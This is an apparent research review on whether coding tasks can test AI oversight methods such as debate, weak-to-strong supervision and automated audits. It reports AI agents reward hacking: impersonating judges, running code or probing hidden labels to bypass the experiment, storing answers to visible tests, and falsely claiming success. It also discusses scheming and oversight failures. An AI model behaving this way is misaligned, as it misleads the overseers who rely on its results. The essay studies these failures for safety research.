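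Christiano's reasoning depends on the date. On this account, most useful safety work will happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones, so a week lost in 2018 mattered little. A week lost when those systems are near matters much more, and there is less time left for progress to slow down again. His argument for accepting the spillover from early RLHF may therefore not apply to the same amount of spillover from work on coding agents in 2026.

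People also disagree about how much of the gain would have come anyway. For code, the answer depends on the kind of work. Companies will find everyday bugs with or without safety researchers, but they have less reason to find out whether a judge can detect a program that a model wrote to deceive it. The argument that the gain would have come anyway is therefore strongest for work on everyday bugs, which is also where safety researchers are least needed.

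The last dispute is whether safety and capability can be separated in this work. Hendrycks and Mazeika showed that researchers could improve the detection of unusual inputs without making an image classifier much more accurate. Ren and colleagues' data suggest that the answer can depend on the measure used. One measure of how well models know their own limits had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another measure of the same property had a correlation of 20.1%. Oversight of code has no equivalent result yet, and one would probably be hard to get, because an overseer has to understand a program to find what is wrong with it. Separating the uses may be easier. A company can use the same reviewer to catch bugs in finished software without training the next model on its verdicts. But researchers who publish the method can't control whether a company trains on those verdicts.

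## The objection that lessons from checkable work may not carry over

Some researchers also doubt that code is a good choice because coding tasks with tests need oversight least. A developer can train a coding model on the tests without an overseer's opinion of the program. Oversight matters most for *fuzzy tasks*, such as planning research or deciding whether a model is safe to release, where there is no easy and agreed way to tell a good result from a bad one. Results on code may therefore be a poor guide to how well oversight methods work on fuzzy tasks.

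### Where tests exist, developers can use the tests

*Test-based reward training* is reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from running tests rather than from an overseer's judgement. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of oversight with the mathematical equivalent, a reward for matching the known final answer. They concede that anyone with such answers would simply train on them.

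The Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model in three ways. One version was rewarded for matching the known answer. Another was rewarded for convincing a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that its solution was right. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times on each solution, so if six votes accepted it, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

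On problems kept out of training, accuracy peaked at 77.3% with the known answers, 72.6% with the judge alone and 74.7% with debate. Debate therefore closed (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between the weakly supervised result and the best possible one. This share is called the *performance gap recovered*. Debate also needed more training steps than the judge alone, so a company with the known answers would have had little reason to use it.

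Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to track the accuracy of a model trained without them. With the judge alone, the solver began to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by the time training was 60% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. On a fuzzy task, that stability would matter more than the extra two points, because developers without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

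The answer key still shaped the method, although it never entered the debate reward. In early trials the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited its word count. They also tried showing the judge two solutions at once, making the solver number its steps, and allowing draws. None of these changes did better than the judge alone, and some did worse. Researchers working on a fuzzy task could make the same changes but would struggle to tell which ones helped.

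### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give the strongest version of the objection in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which examines the plan to hand alignment research over to AI agents. Like the CriticGPT researchers, they count writing code as "crisp" work, on which experts can agree.

Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically wrong, which they call *hard to supervise*. A task can be fuzzy without being hard to supervise. It is hard to write down a rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people recognise buses reliably, so a developer can train a model on their answers.

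Their main example is an estimate of the chance that a company's next model is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. Nobody can safely give the model a chance to do serious harm to see what it does, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the model itself. Somebody may eventually notice a bug in the hospital software because it produces a wrong dose, but a mistaken safety assessment can look exactly like a sound one until the company releases the model.

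People make mistakes of this kind without AI. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the existence of the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and they abandoned it only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Physicists could keep testing the idea, and being wrong in the meantime did little harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on the same process, because one overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

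They expect the errors in agents' research to be even harder to spot than those in people's. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes. An agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Because agents share training data and often the same underlying model, they tend to make the same mistakes. They can also produce so much research that nobody sees how the pieces depend on one another. People may be unable to follow the arguments that agents need for very advanced AI.

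Some of this already happens on coding tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite results from impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. Evaluators could recognise these reports as false because they knew the tasks had no honest solution. They would not have that knowledge when judging a research proposal.

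### Ten papers with one assumption

Shared mistakes are particularly dangerous when someone combines many results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 50% chance of being a schemer. Ten papers each report a reassuring result that a safe model would always produce and a scheming model would produce half the time. If the papers are independent, a scheming model would produce all ten results with probability 1/1,024, so the chance that this model is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

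Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers rely on the same false assumption, in which case they would be reassuring whatever the model was like. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten becomes

0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the chance that this model is scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. A reviewer who treated the papers as independent would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 90.

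Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods have no good way to handle this. Debate is supposed to narrow a disagreement to one step that the judge can check, which suits code because a single failing input proves a program wrong. A safety assessment may have no such step, only many uncertain results that depend on one another. Breaking it into smaller questions would still help if each were easier to judge than the whole, but how often that is true is unknown.

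This is a more serious problem than the complaint that code is too easy. Harder programs would not solve it, because an overseer could find every bug in them without having to weigh overlapping evidence.

### Why start with tasks that have answers

The usual reply is that a method has to work somewhere first. The scalable oversight team at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, begins with tasks a computer can check. It thinks a form of debate training that fails on those tasks will almost certainly fail on fuzzy ones. Even Bowkis and colleagues say that most of the experiments they propose need a task with a known answer to stand in for a fuzzy one.

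Arcadia tested debate on 28 questions drawn from programming problems, visual puzzles and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Training models on every version of debate would have been expensive, so the team estimated the effect of training by selecting from many sampled attempts. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged the exchanges, and the team calculated how accurate the solutions would be if each side picked the attempts that did best with the judge. This took about 52,500 calls to the debating model per question, at a cost of roughly $500.

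On the programming problems, picking the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on the visual puzzles, but they reduced accuracy on the Lean proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate. The sample is small, but the benefit of rebuttals on code did not carry over to Lean proofs, which a computer can also check, and research planning differs from code much more than Lean proofs do.

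The two debate studies also differ on how much the critic matters. Arcadia found no clear benefit from selecting better critiques, while Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that debate did no better than the judge alone unless the critic trained alongside the solver. The difference may come from the methods, since choosing among finished answers doesn't let a model learn new ways to fool a judge. But until researchers can settle this on tasks with answer keys, they have little basis for predicting what will happen on tasks without them.

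In an April 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith proposes a way to get from tasks that are easier to check to tasks that are harder to check. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary empirical science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people can do little except think about it. Carlsmith would first automate the empirical work, then have the AI agents doing it run a huge number of experiments on oversight and other ways to evaluate conceptual work.

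Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that empirical work is a safe place to start. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret the model's response. It can get any of these wrong even if its code runs correctly. Carlsmith's plan therefore depends on people noticing bad decisions in research that looks easy to check.

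Ordinary software has fuzzy parts too. Tests can establish whether hospital software calculates the right dose, but not whether a tired nurse will understand its warnings or whether another engineer could safely change it in five years. Researchers could use code to study these fuzzier judgements, but they would lose the advantage of checking answers with tests, because somebody would have to decide which warnings were clear enough.

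### Debate on reading, code and logic in 2024

An early comparison across tasks gives some idea of how well results carry over from one to another. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran debates on 128 questions from each of nine sets. The same grade-school problems served as both the coding and the mathematics questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 32 Python programs for each problem, and the researchers ran them to find one that gave the right answer and one that gave a wrong answer. Two debaters then each argued for one of the two programs.

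The researchers tested four judges and pooled the question sets into three types.

| Type of task | Question sets | Debate against consultancy | Debate against the judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with the text hidden from the judge | Long stories, short articles, science questions with an expert's explanation | Debate better | Debate better, except with the weakest judge |
| Nothing hidden | School maths with Python, logic, exams, difficult science, common misconceptions | Debate better | Little or no advantage |
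| Images and text | College-level questions | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

The results in the middle row varied with the judge. Debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), but its effect on Gemini 1.0 Pro was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better without debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself. Because these tests combine code with logic and exams, they can't establish whether debate works differently on code. Results differed most clearly between tasks that hid a text from the judge and tasks that didn't.

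A researcher who studied only the reading tasks would have expected too much of debate on other tasks, and one who studied only the middle row might have given up on a method that helps when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. This weakens Arcadia's argument for starting with checkable tasks. If debate fails on code, it may be because the judge could already check the program without help, which won't be true of every fuzzy task.

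Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic, and the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Six of these questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a convenient interpretation. A more capable judge should make fewer logical errors, but those six questions would remain ambiguous.

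The critics in the 2026 mathematics study learned a similar trick. They criticized a problem's wording, for example for not specifying whether a number had to be real or complex. This sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. Mathematics leaves little room for such arguments, so the trick might earn a critic much more reward if it trained on a question that leaves a lot of room for them, like "is this research plan promising?"

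### Agents that searched for an oversight method

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) provides better evidence on transfer, because researchers applied methods developed on one task to other tasks. The study concerned *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future model that people can't fully judge.

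Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe the set-up. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with four billion. The student had to judge which of two chat replies was better, whether a mathematical solution was correct, or whether a program was correct. The researchers scored each training method by the performance gap recovered:

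(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best score − teacher's score)

The student's best score is its score after training on the true labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of cases right and the student could reach 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% after training on the teacher's labels has recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 0.97.

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods on the chat task, and the best fraction they reached was 0.23. Anthropic then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same task, each with its own workspace and a slightly different suggestion about where to begin. The agents shared findings on a forum, exchanged code, and submitted predictions to a server that scored them. After five days and 800 combined hours, they reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

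The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. This inflated the 0.97. The results from moving two of the methods to new tasks are more informative, because there they could adjust the settings but not redesign the methods.

| Method | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
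| The agents' second-best | 0.75 | Worse than the weak teacher's labels alone |

The best method kept nearly all of its advantage on mathematics and about half of it on code, where it still did twice as well as the human-tuned methods. The second-best method relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate on code. The result therefore depended on what the student already knew about the subject. Someone who wanted to use either method on research plans would need to know how accurate the student's untrained guesses were, which they could measure only with an answer key.

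The transfer also went in the opposite direction from the one at issue. The agents developed their methods on people's preferences between chat replies, which are fuzzy but fairly easy to judge, and the researchers then applied those methods to mathematics and code. Success in that direction doesn't show that a method developed on code would work on chat, let alone on a task people judge badly.

### The trial on a production model

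Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system and a set of preferences about helpfulness. The improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

The method corrects the weak teacher's labels by combining them with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time in similar cases, but the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. The combined probability that A is better is

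(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.37

so the corrected label leans towards B. If the strong model had no preference, the answer would be 0.7, and the label would simply follow the teacher. Something close to this happened with Sonnet 4, whose preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences in the wrong way, since they tried only a forced choice between two letters.

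The trial doesn't rule out success at that scale. Anthropic's announcement calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap on chat, well below the best. One failed trial of a method that wasn't the strongest is weak evidence about the others. The trial does confirm, as the researchers note, that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

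### The agent that ran the code

The agents also cheated. On the coding task, the student was supposed to learn from the weak teacher how to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. One agent instead wrote tests, ran the programs and used the results as its answers, so it could get a high score without using the teacher's labels or anything the student had learned.

Running the programs is the right choice for a company that wants working software, but it invalidates an oversight experiment, because the score no longer depends on whether a strong model can learn from a weak teacher. The agent had found the same shortcut that makes test-based reward training attractive. Anyone with a computer can check code by running it, so experimenters have to stop participants from doing so. A research plan can't be checked this way, so a method that depends on this shortcut would not help there.

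In mathematics too, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Wen and colleagues kept mathematics and code out of the main search because agents kept finding ways to solve them without weak supervision. They preferred chat because it was harder to cheat on. Other oversight researchers choose code because it is easy to check, but that ease of checking made it a worse place to develop this method.

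Other exploits had less to do with the subject. Some agents worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. One trained models from many random starting points, kept whichever happened to score best, and repeated the process. Another guessed which model had written each program, then used that model's record to predict whether the program was correct. Anthropic caught and disqualified the cheating entries, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Attempts to block them led the agents to new ones.

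Anthropic hopes a weak-to-strong method that works across many subjects could eventually train agents to judge fuzzier work. Its researchers can recognise the tricks agents use now because they know what a legitimate solution looks like and can compare the predictions with true labels. An agent that found a way to make research plans look good to its weak teacher would be much harder to catch.

### Looking for a test from code to fuzzy work

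The most direct evidence would come from a study that trained or tested an oversight method on code and then measured it on a fuzzy task. A limited search of research from 2025 and 2026 found none. Elasky and colleagues describe transfer from their debates to fuzzier tasks as a hypothesis.

The closest result is in *Critique-Coder* (2025), which describes a four-billion-parameter model trained to criticise code as well as write it. On four kinds of logic puzzle, it scored an average of 6.1 points higher than the original model and 4.0 points higher than a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Learning to criticise code evidently helped with something other than code. But the puzzles have definite answers, and the model was solving them rather than helping an overseer judge somebody else's work.

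CriticGPT found errors in answers that mostly didn't involve code, which is closer to a test on fuzzy tasks. That is encouraging for ordinary mistakes that a person can recognise once somebody points them out. The result doesn't cover the cases that worry Bowkis and colleagues, in which the person would judge wrongly even after the mistake was pointed out.

A later project suggests that methods carry over better when researchers develop them using several tests at once. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. For each behaviour, the agents developed methods using three to five tests, and the researchers kept another test hidden. The top-ranked method improved on the untrained model's hidden-test results for all ten behaviours.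 When agents used only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

The project also had more success at scale than the trial on Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. These behaviours are less clearly defined than a program failure, so the result counts against the view that progress is limited to tasks with exact answers.

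But Chen and colleagues still had benchmarks and audits to measure their results against, and a model conducted the audits. Citing Bowkis and colleagues, they warn that their own results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Their findings give researchers a reason to test a method on other tasks as well as code before trusting it, but don't show whether any number of measurable tasks would be enough to prepare an overseer for one that nobody can measure.

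## Whether coding experiments reproduce the problem they model

A coding experiment is informative about oversight only if its answer key is correct and the overseer would struggle to judge the programs without help. Either condition can fail without the experimenters noticing.

### A program that passes its tests

Suppose the hospital wants a warning whenever a patient is due two doses within four hours of each other. A model writes a function that takes the two times, in hours on a 24-hour clock, and gives the warning if `abs(second - first) < 4`. The function passes both visible tests, which check that doses at 8:00 and 10:00 trigger the warning and that doses at 8:00 and 14:00 don't. But if a nurse enters doses for 23:00 and 1:00 the next day, the function calculates a difference of 22 hours and gives no warning, although the doses are two hours apart.

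A hidden test with one time on each side of midnight would catch this fault. If the hidden tests also lack such a case, the experimenters will label the program correct, and an overseer who spots the fault and rejects the program will lose a point.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far visible tests can overstate the quality of a program. They asked coding agents to build 30 systems, from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to the kernel of an operating system (about 110,000). Each visible test checks one feature. The hidden tests combine features in ways the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests check separately that it can join two tables and that it can group rows, and a hidden test might ask for both in one query. The score is

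gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a join.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of the quality of their work, and the gap grew with the size of the program. The paper's abstract says it grew by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The detailed analysis gives about 27 points, and that figure is for the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeded. On this trend, the gap in bad runs would be about 50 points wider for the kernel than for the JSON parser. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

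Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but deliberate cheating was rare. In the clearest case, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates C programs into machine instructions. It compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept whichever version did best on the visible tests.

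Most of the gap came from unfinished work like the database, and an honest programmer who found combining features difficult would produce the same gap. When agents could see tests of combined features, the database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's rose by 25 and several others barely changed. For an oversight experiment, the agent's motives matter less than whether the program is labeled correctly, because a program that doesn't work passes the visible tests either way.

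Close human supervision doesn't remove the problem. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under continuous supervision. The compiler had passed a well-known suite of over 900 test programs, and it passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but also accepted invalid ones, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The suite used during development couldn't have revealed this because it checked only valid programs.

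### What maintainers and auditors found

Maintainers, the people who run software projects, also reject many patches that pass the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches meant to fix issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, didn't tell them who had written each patch. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%.

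Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. A model's measured ability can depend heavily on how its work is graded. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half of the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when the tests graded its work. When maintainers graded it, that task length fell to about 8 minutes.

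Some of these rejections were for bad style, which doesn't show that the tests were wrong about whether the software worked. Others were for real faults that the tests had missed, where the patch broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. The maintainers' judgments are an imperfect standard too, since they would have rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted.

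Tests can also fail good programs. METR found this in only one of 27 issues it checked, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a much worse result for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. Models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the tasks broken, while experienced engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests required details that were missing from the instructions, so working programs failed. Others checked too little, so incomplete programs passed. OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

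An overseer scored against such labels can lose points for accepting good programs and for rejecting bad ones. The 90% false-positive rate in the February debates was also later attributed to a mismatch between tests and instructions.

### Rubrics in place of tests

Some recent benchmarks no longer score attempts by tests alone. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Surge AI, presents 60 tasks written by senior engineers, each with a hidden list of criteria. A model grades each attempt by reading what the agent did and running its code, and treats test results as one piece of evidence. Of the 374 criteria that can fail an attempt outright, 54% concern something other than whether the code works.

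In one task, the user asks the agent to correct a typo in a configuration file. The correction is trivial, but applying it could replace the equipment that distributes traffic among the servers, and a good engineer would warn the user first. In another, the user of a charity app asks for a way to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built one, and its 267 tests passed, but the app already had this feature and Opus had come across the code for it.

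Claude Fable 5.2 did best, passing 52.2% of its attempts. The engineers built every task around something a leading model had got wrong, so this score doesn't estimate how often Fable fails at ordinary work. Heiner and colleagues also describe FrontierCode, a benchmark in which maintainers write the criteria and a patch scores zero if it fails any essential criterion.

Rubrics cover more of what engineers care about, but the answer key is less certain. Two engineers agreed on 85% of criteria, and three model graders agreed with an engineer about as often. The 85% probably overstates how often the engineers would agree independently, because both saw the model graders' verdict before giving their own whenever the graders were unanimous. A task has about six criteria that can fail an attempt. If disagreements were independent, two engineers would agree on all six only about 38% of the time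 (0.85⁶), though they might still agree that the attempt should fail. An oversight experiment that used these rubrics would therefore have trouble distinguishing an overseer's mistake from a reasonable difference of opinion.

### Non-programmers who could follow the code

Even with a perfect answer key, an experiment can fail because the overseer doesn't need help. Researchers at New York University had this problem when they tried to create a much larger gap than the reading experiments had. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes their use of people with no programming experience to judge questions about code, as a stand-in for experts judging AI systems that understand things no person does.

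Judges saw a Python function, an input and two possible outputs, one of which was a plausible but wrong answer written by GPT-4. Either two models debated the outputs, or a single consultant argued for one chosen at random. Judges could question the models and use a search engine. Running the function showed which output was correct, so the ground truth was about as sound as it can be.

The researchers used consultancy partly to check the experiment itself. If the models had a large, exploitable knowledge advantage over the judges, a consultant arguing for the wrong output should often have convinced them. Five judges each completed two debates and two consultancies in each of two pilots. The percentages in the table are the judges' average confidence in the correct answer.

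| Pilot | Questions | Models | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short, easy functions (HumanEval) | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 right (75.5%) | 10 of 10 right (82%) |
| 2 | Harder interview-style problems (APPS) | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 right (65.5%) | 9 of 10 right (70%) |

Consultants who argued for the wrong answer hardly fooled anyone. In the first pilot, one had to defend the claim that a function counting sentences that begin with "I" would return 1 for "Hello world". It appealed to the function's "abstract" and "metaphorical" meaning, and the judge saw through it. In the second pilot, a consultant asserted that 14 was less than 5. Judges in that pilot were surer of the right answer when the consultant argued against it (87.5%) than when the consultant argued for it (65.6%), although the averages imply that only two of the ten consultants argued for the wrong answer.

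Some judges didn't need the models. One reported working through the calculation step by step and reaching one of the two outputs unaided. Both mistakes in the first pilot's debates concerned a function that looks like a routine for converting a number to another base, but repeatedly subtracts the base instead of dividing by it. For the number 8 in base 3, it returns 222, the remainders of 8, 5 and 2 after division by 3, while a proper conversion gives 22. Someone who knows only how to subtract and find remainders can answer this question correctly, though it could mislead a programmer who recognises the usual routine.

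The researchers had trouble getting the models to lie well. GPT-4 Turbo kept to vague, general arguments however they prompted it. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading the judge, so they removed those hints. On easy questions it still refused or changed sides. On harder questions it was more willing to argue for the wrong answer, but the model defending the right one also made many more mistakes. Giving each debater a step-by-step record of the program's run, altered where necessary to support the wrong answer, helped only a little.

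They also expected a capable liar to invent false rules of Python, which judges would have to look up. Judges made only about one or two searches per session, and sometimes searched for only a variable name. A reader suggested that the judges could have asked both models what to search for.

The researchers dropped the project in this form. They concluded that the setting was invalid because they couldn't produce persuasive dishonest models, and wrote that they did not regard the project as a negative result for debate. That seems right, and the scores couldn't have counted for much against debate anyway, because with ten sessions per condition, chance alone would often produce a difference as large as 8 against 10. The high consultancy scores are more informative, since they show that a judge's lack of programming experience doesn't guarantee a gap that a model can exploit.

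### Ten minutes to check a program

Experiments can reproduce a lack of time more easily than a lack of understanding, and time is also the hospital engineer's main difficulty. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave ten students of computer science or electronic engineering ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a difficult problem. The students could write and run their own tests. The researchers determined whether the program was correct using a fuller set, which averaged 34 tests per problem.

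The researchers wanted to know whether training on human approval makes wrong programs harder to catch. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train on, so they used a substitute. Students in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a small coding model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation among the students' own verdicts.

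After the model was trained, the share of its programs that students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. The researchers would have reported an improvement if they had recorded only approval. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for. Some of its programs passed every test the students wrote but failed the full set of tests.

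Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. However, they don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

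The programming experiment studied human feedback only indirectly, because its reward came from two tests rather than from people. At most, it shows that a model trained to pass a few easy tests can write incorrect programs that people who rely on similar tests accept. That would still be an oversight failure, and the researchers could detect it only because they had better tests than the students.

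### When a weak reviewer has something to check

In the October 2026 study of coding agents' patches, Guo and colleagues asked what would let a weaker model review a stronger one's work. They call a disputed claim *groundable* if the reviewer can settle it with an independent check, such as running a test. To find out how much such a check could help, they gave six reviewers an organised summary of each submission and later added the official test results. The table covers 122 submissions they had not used to choose the format.

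| Reviewer | Summary: bad work rejected | Summary: good work rejected | With test results: bad work rejected | With test results: good work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

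With only the summary, the reviewers could hardly tell good work from bad. Each reviewer's rejection rate was at most 10 percentage points higher for bad submissions than for good ones, and the larger models did little better than the smaller ones. The reviewers needed help, so the task did contain a real gap between their ability and what the task required.

The reviewers given test results scored well, but the same tests had supplied the labels, so these reviewers more or less had the answers already. Guo and colleagues present the scores as an upper limit. Even with the test results, Qwen-2.5 72B rejected nearly half of the good submissions. An overseer with the decisive test is in much the same position as the agent that ran programs to get its answers.

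A realistic reviewer has to find its own checks. Guo and colleagues built a system that first rejects submissions with no changes, then looks for errors that the patch introduced, then runs a model-written test for the task. If none of these steps decides the case, Llama-3.1 8B decides or abstains. The automatic steps decided 36 of 121 cases. The system rejected 76% of the bad submissions and 66% of the good ones, which is only slightly better than the reviewers did with a summary. Llama made 19 of the 21 rejections of good submissions.

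### What limits an automated audit

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) used programs that, much like the dose warning, passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs, and the auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, saw the instructions, the visible tests and the code. In one reading, the auditor flagged 10.7% of the 110 wrong programs. Over eight separate readings, it flagged 30.0% of them at least once, along with 16.0% of the correct ones. Over twenty readings in total, three different models flagged 48.2% of the wrong programs and 36.0% of the correct ones.

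These figures depend heavily on what counts as a flag. The table compares eight readings by each of two auditors, counting first only the problems serious enough to block the program and then every problem.

| Auditor | What counts | Wrong programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Blocking problems | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Any problem | 34.5% | 19.3% |
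| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Blocking problems | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Any problem | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Sonnet looks nearly useless as an auditor under the stricter rule but much more thorough than the other model under the looser one. It often noticed something wrong but didn't consider it serious enough to block the program. The comparison isn't exact, because the two models also ran with different sampling settings. In a smaller trial with 56 wrong programs, adding one sentence that asked the auditor to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the number it flagged from 10 to 25. The added sentence may also have increased false alarms, but the sample was too small to tell.

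The answer key may account for part of the low detection rate. The first three groups of auditors all missed the same 57 wrong programs, and two model raters judged that the instructions for 44 of them didn't settle what the hidden test expected. The dose warning has the same ambiguity. If doses are exactly four hours apart, the function gives no warning, but "within four hours" could reasonably include them. A hidden test for that case would mark the function as wrong and penalise an overseer who had read the instructions differently. The raters made these judgements after the results were known, and one of them was the agent that had run the study, so 44 is a tentative count. Auditors also flagged many programs with similarly unclear instructions, so ambiguity can't explain every miss.

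Dong also tested reports of scientific calculations. A program checked that every number in a report matched its source. It caught all 49 reports that contradicted their sources but none of the 25 in which someone had entered the same false number everywhere. The model auditor flagged 23 of those 25, mostly by redoing the calculation from the code. In one case, the report gave a value of 1,000 and the auditor worked out that it should be 1. A reviewer can check a result independently in this way when the calculation is short enough to repeat.

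The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 reports that were supposed to be free of faults. Dong read all 12 objections and found that eight correctly identified mistakes in how the experiment had been built, so counting them as false alarms would have unfairly lowered the auditor's score.

### Coding tasks that meet both conditions

If the instructions clearly cover doses on either side of midnight, one missed warning proves the program wrong, but the program may still have a fault however many correct warnings it gives. An overseer's false-positive rate, meaning how often it approves programs with a demonstrated fault, is therefore a safer measurement than its overall accuracy, which also depends on programs labelled correct that may have undetected faults.

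| Task | Soundness of the answer key | Gap between overseer and work |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what a short function returns | Very high | Often small, since a careful person can trace it |
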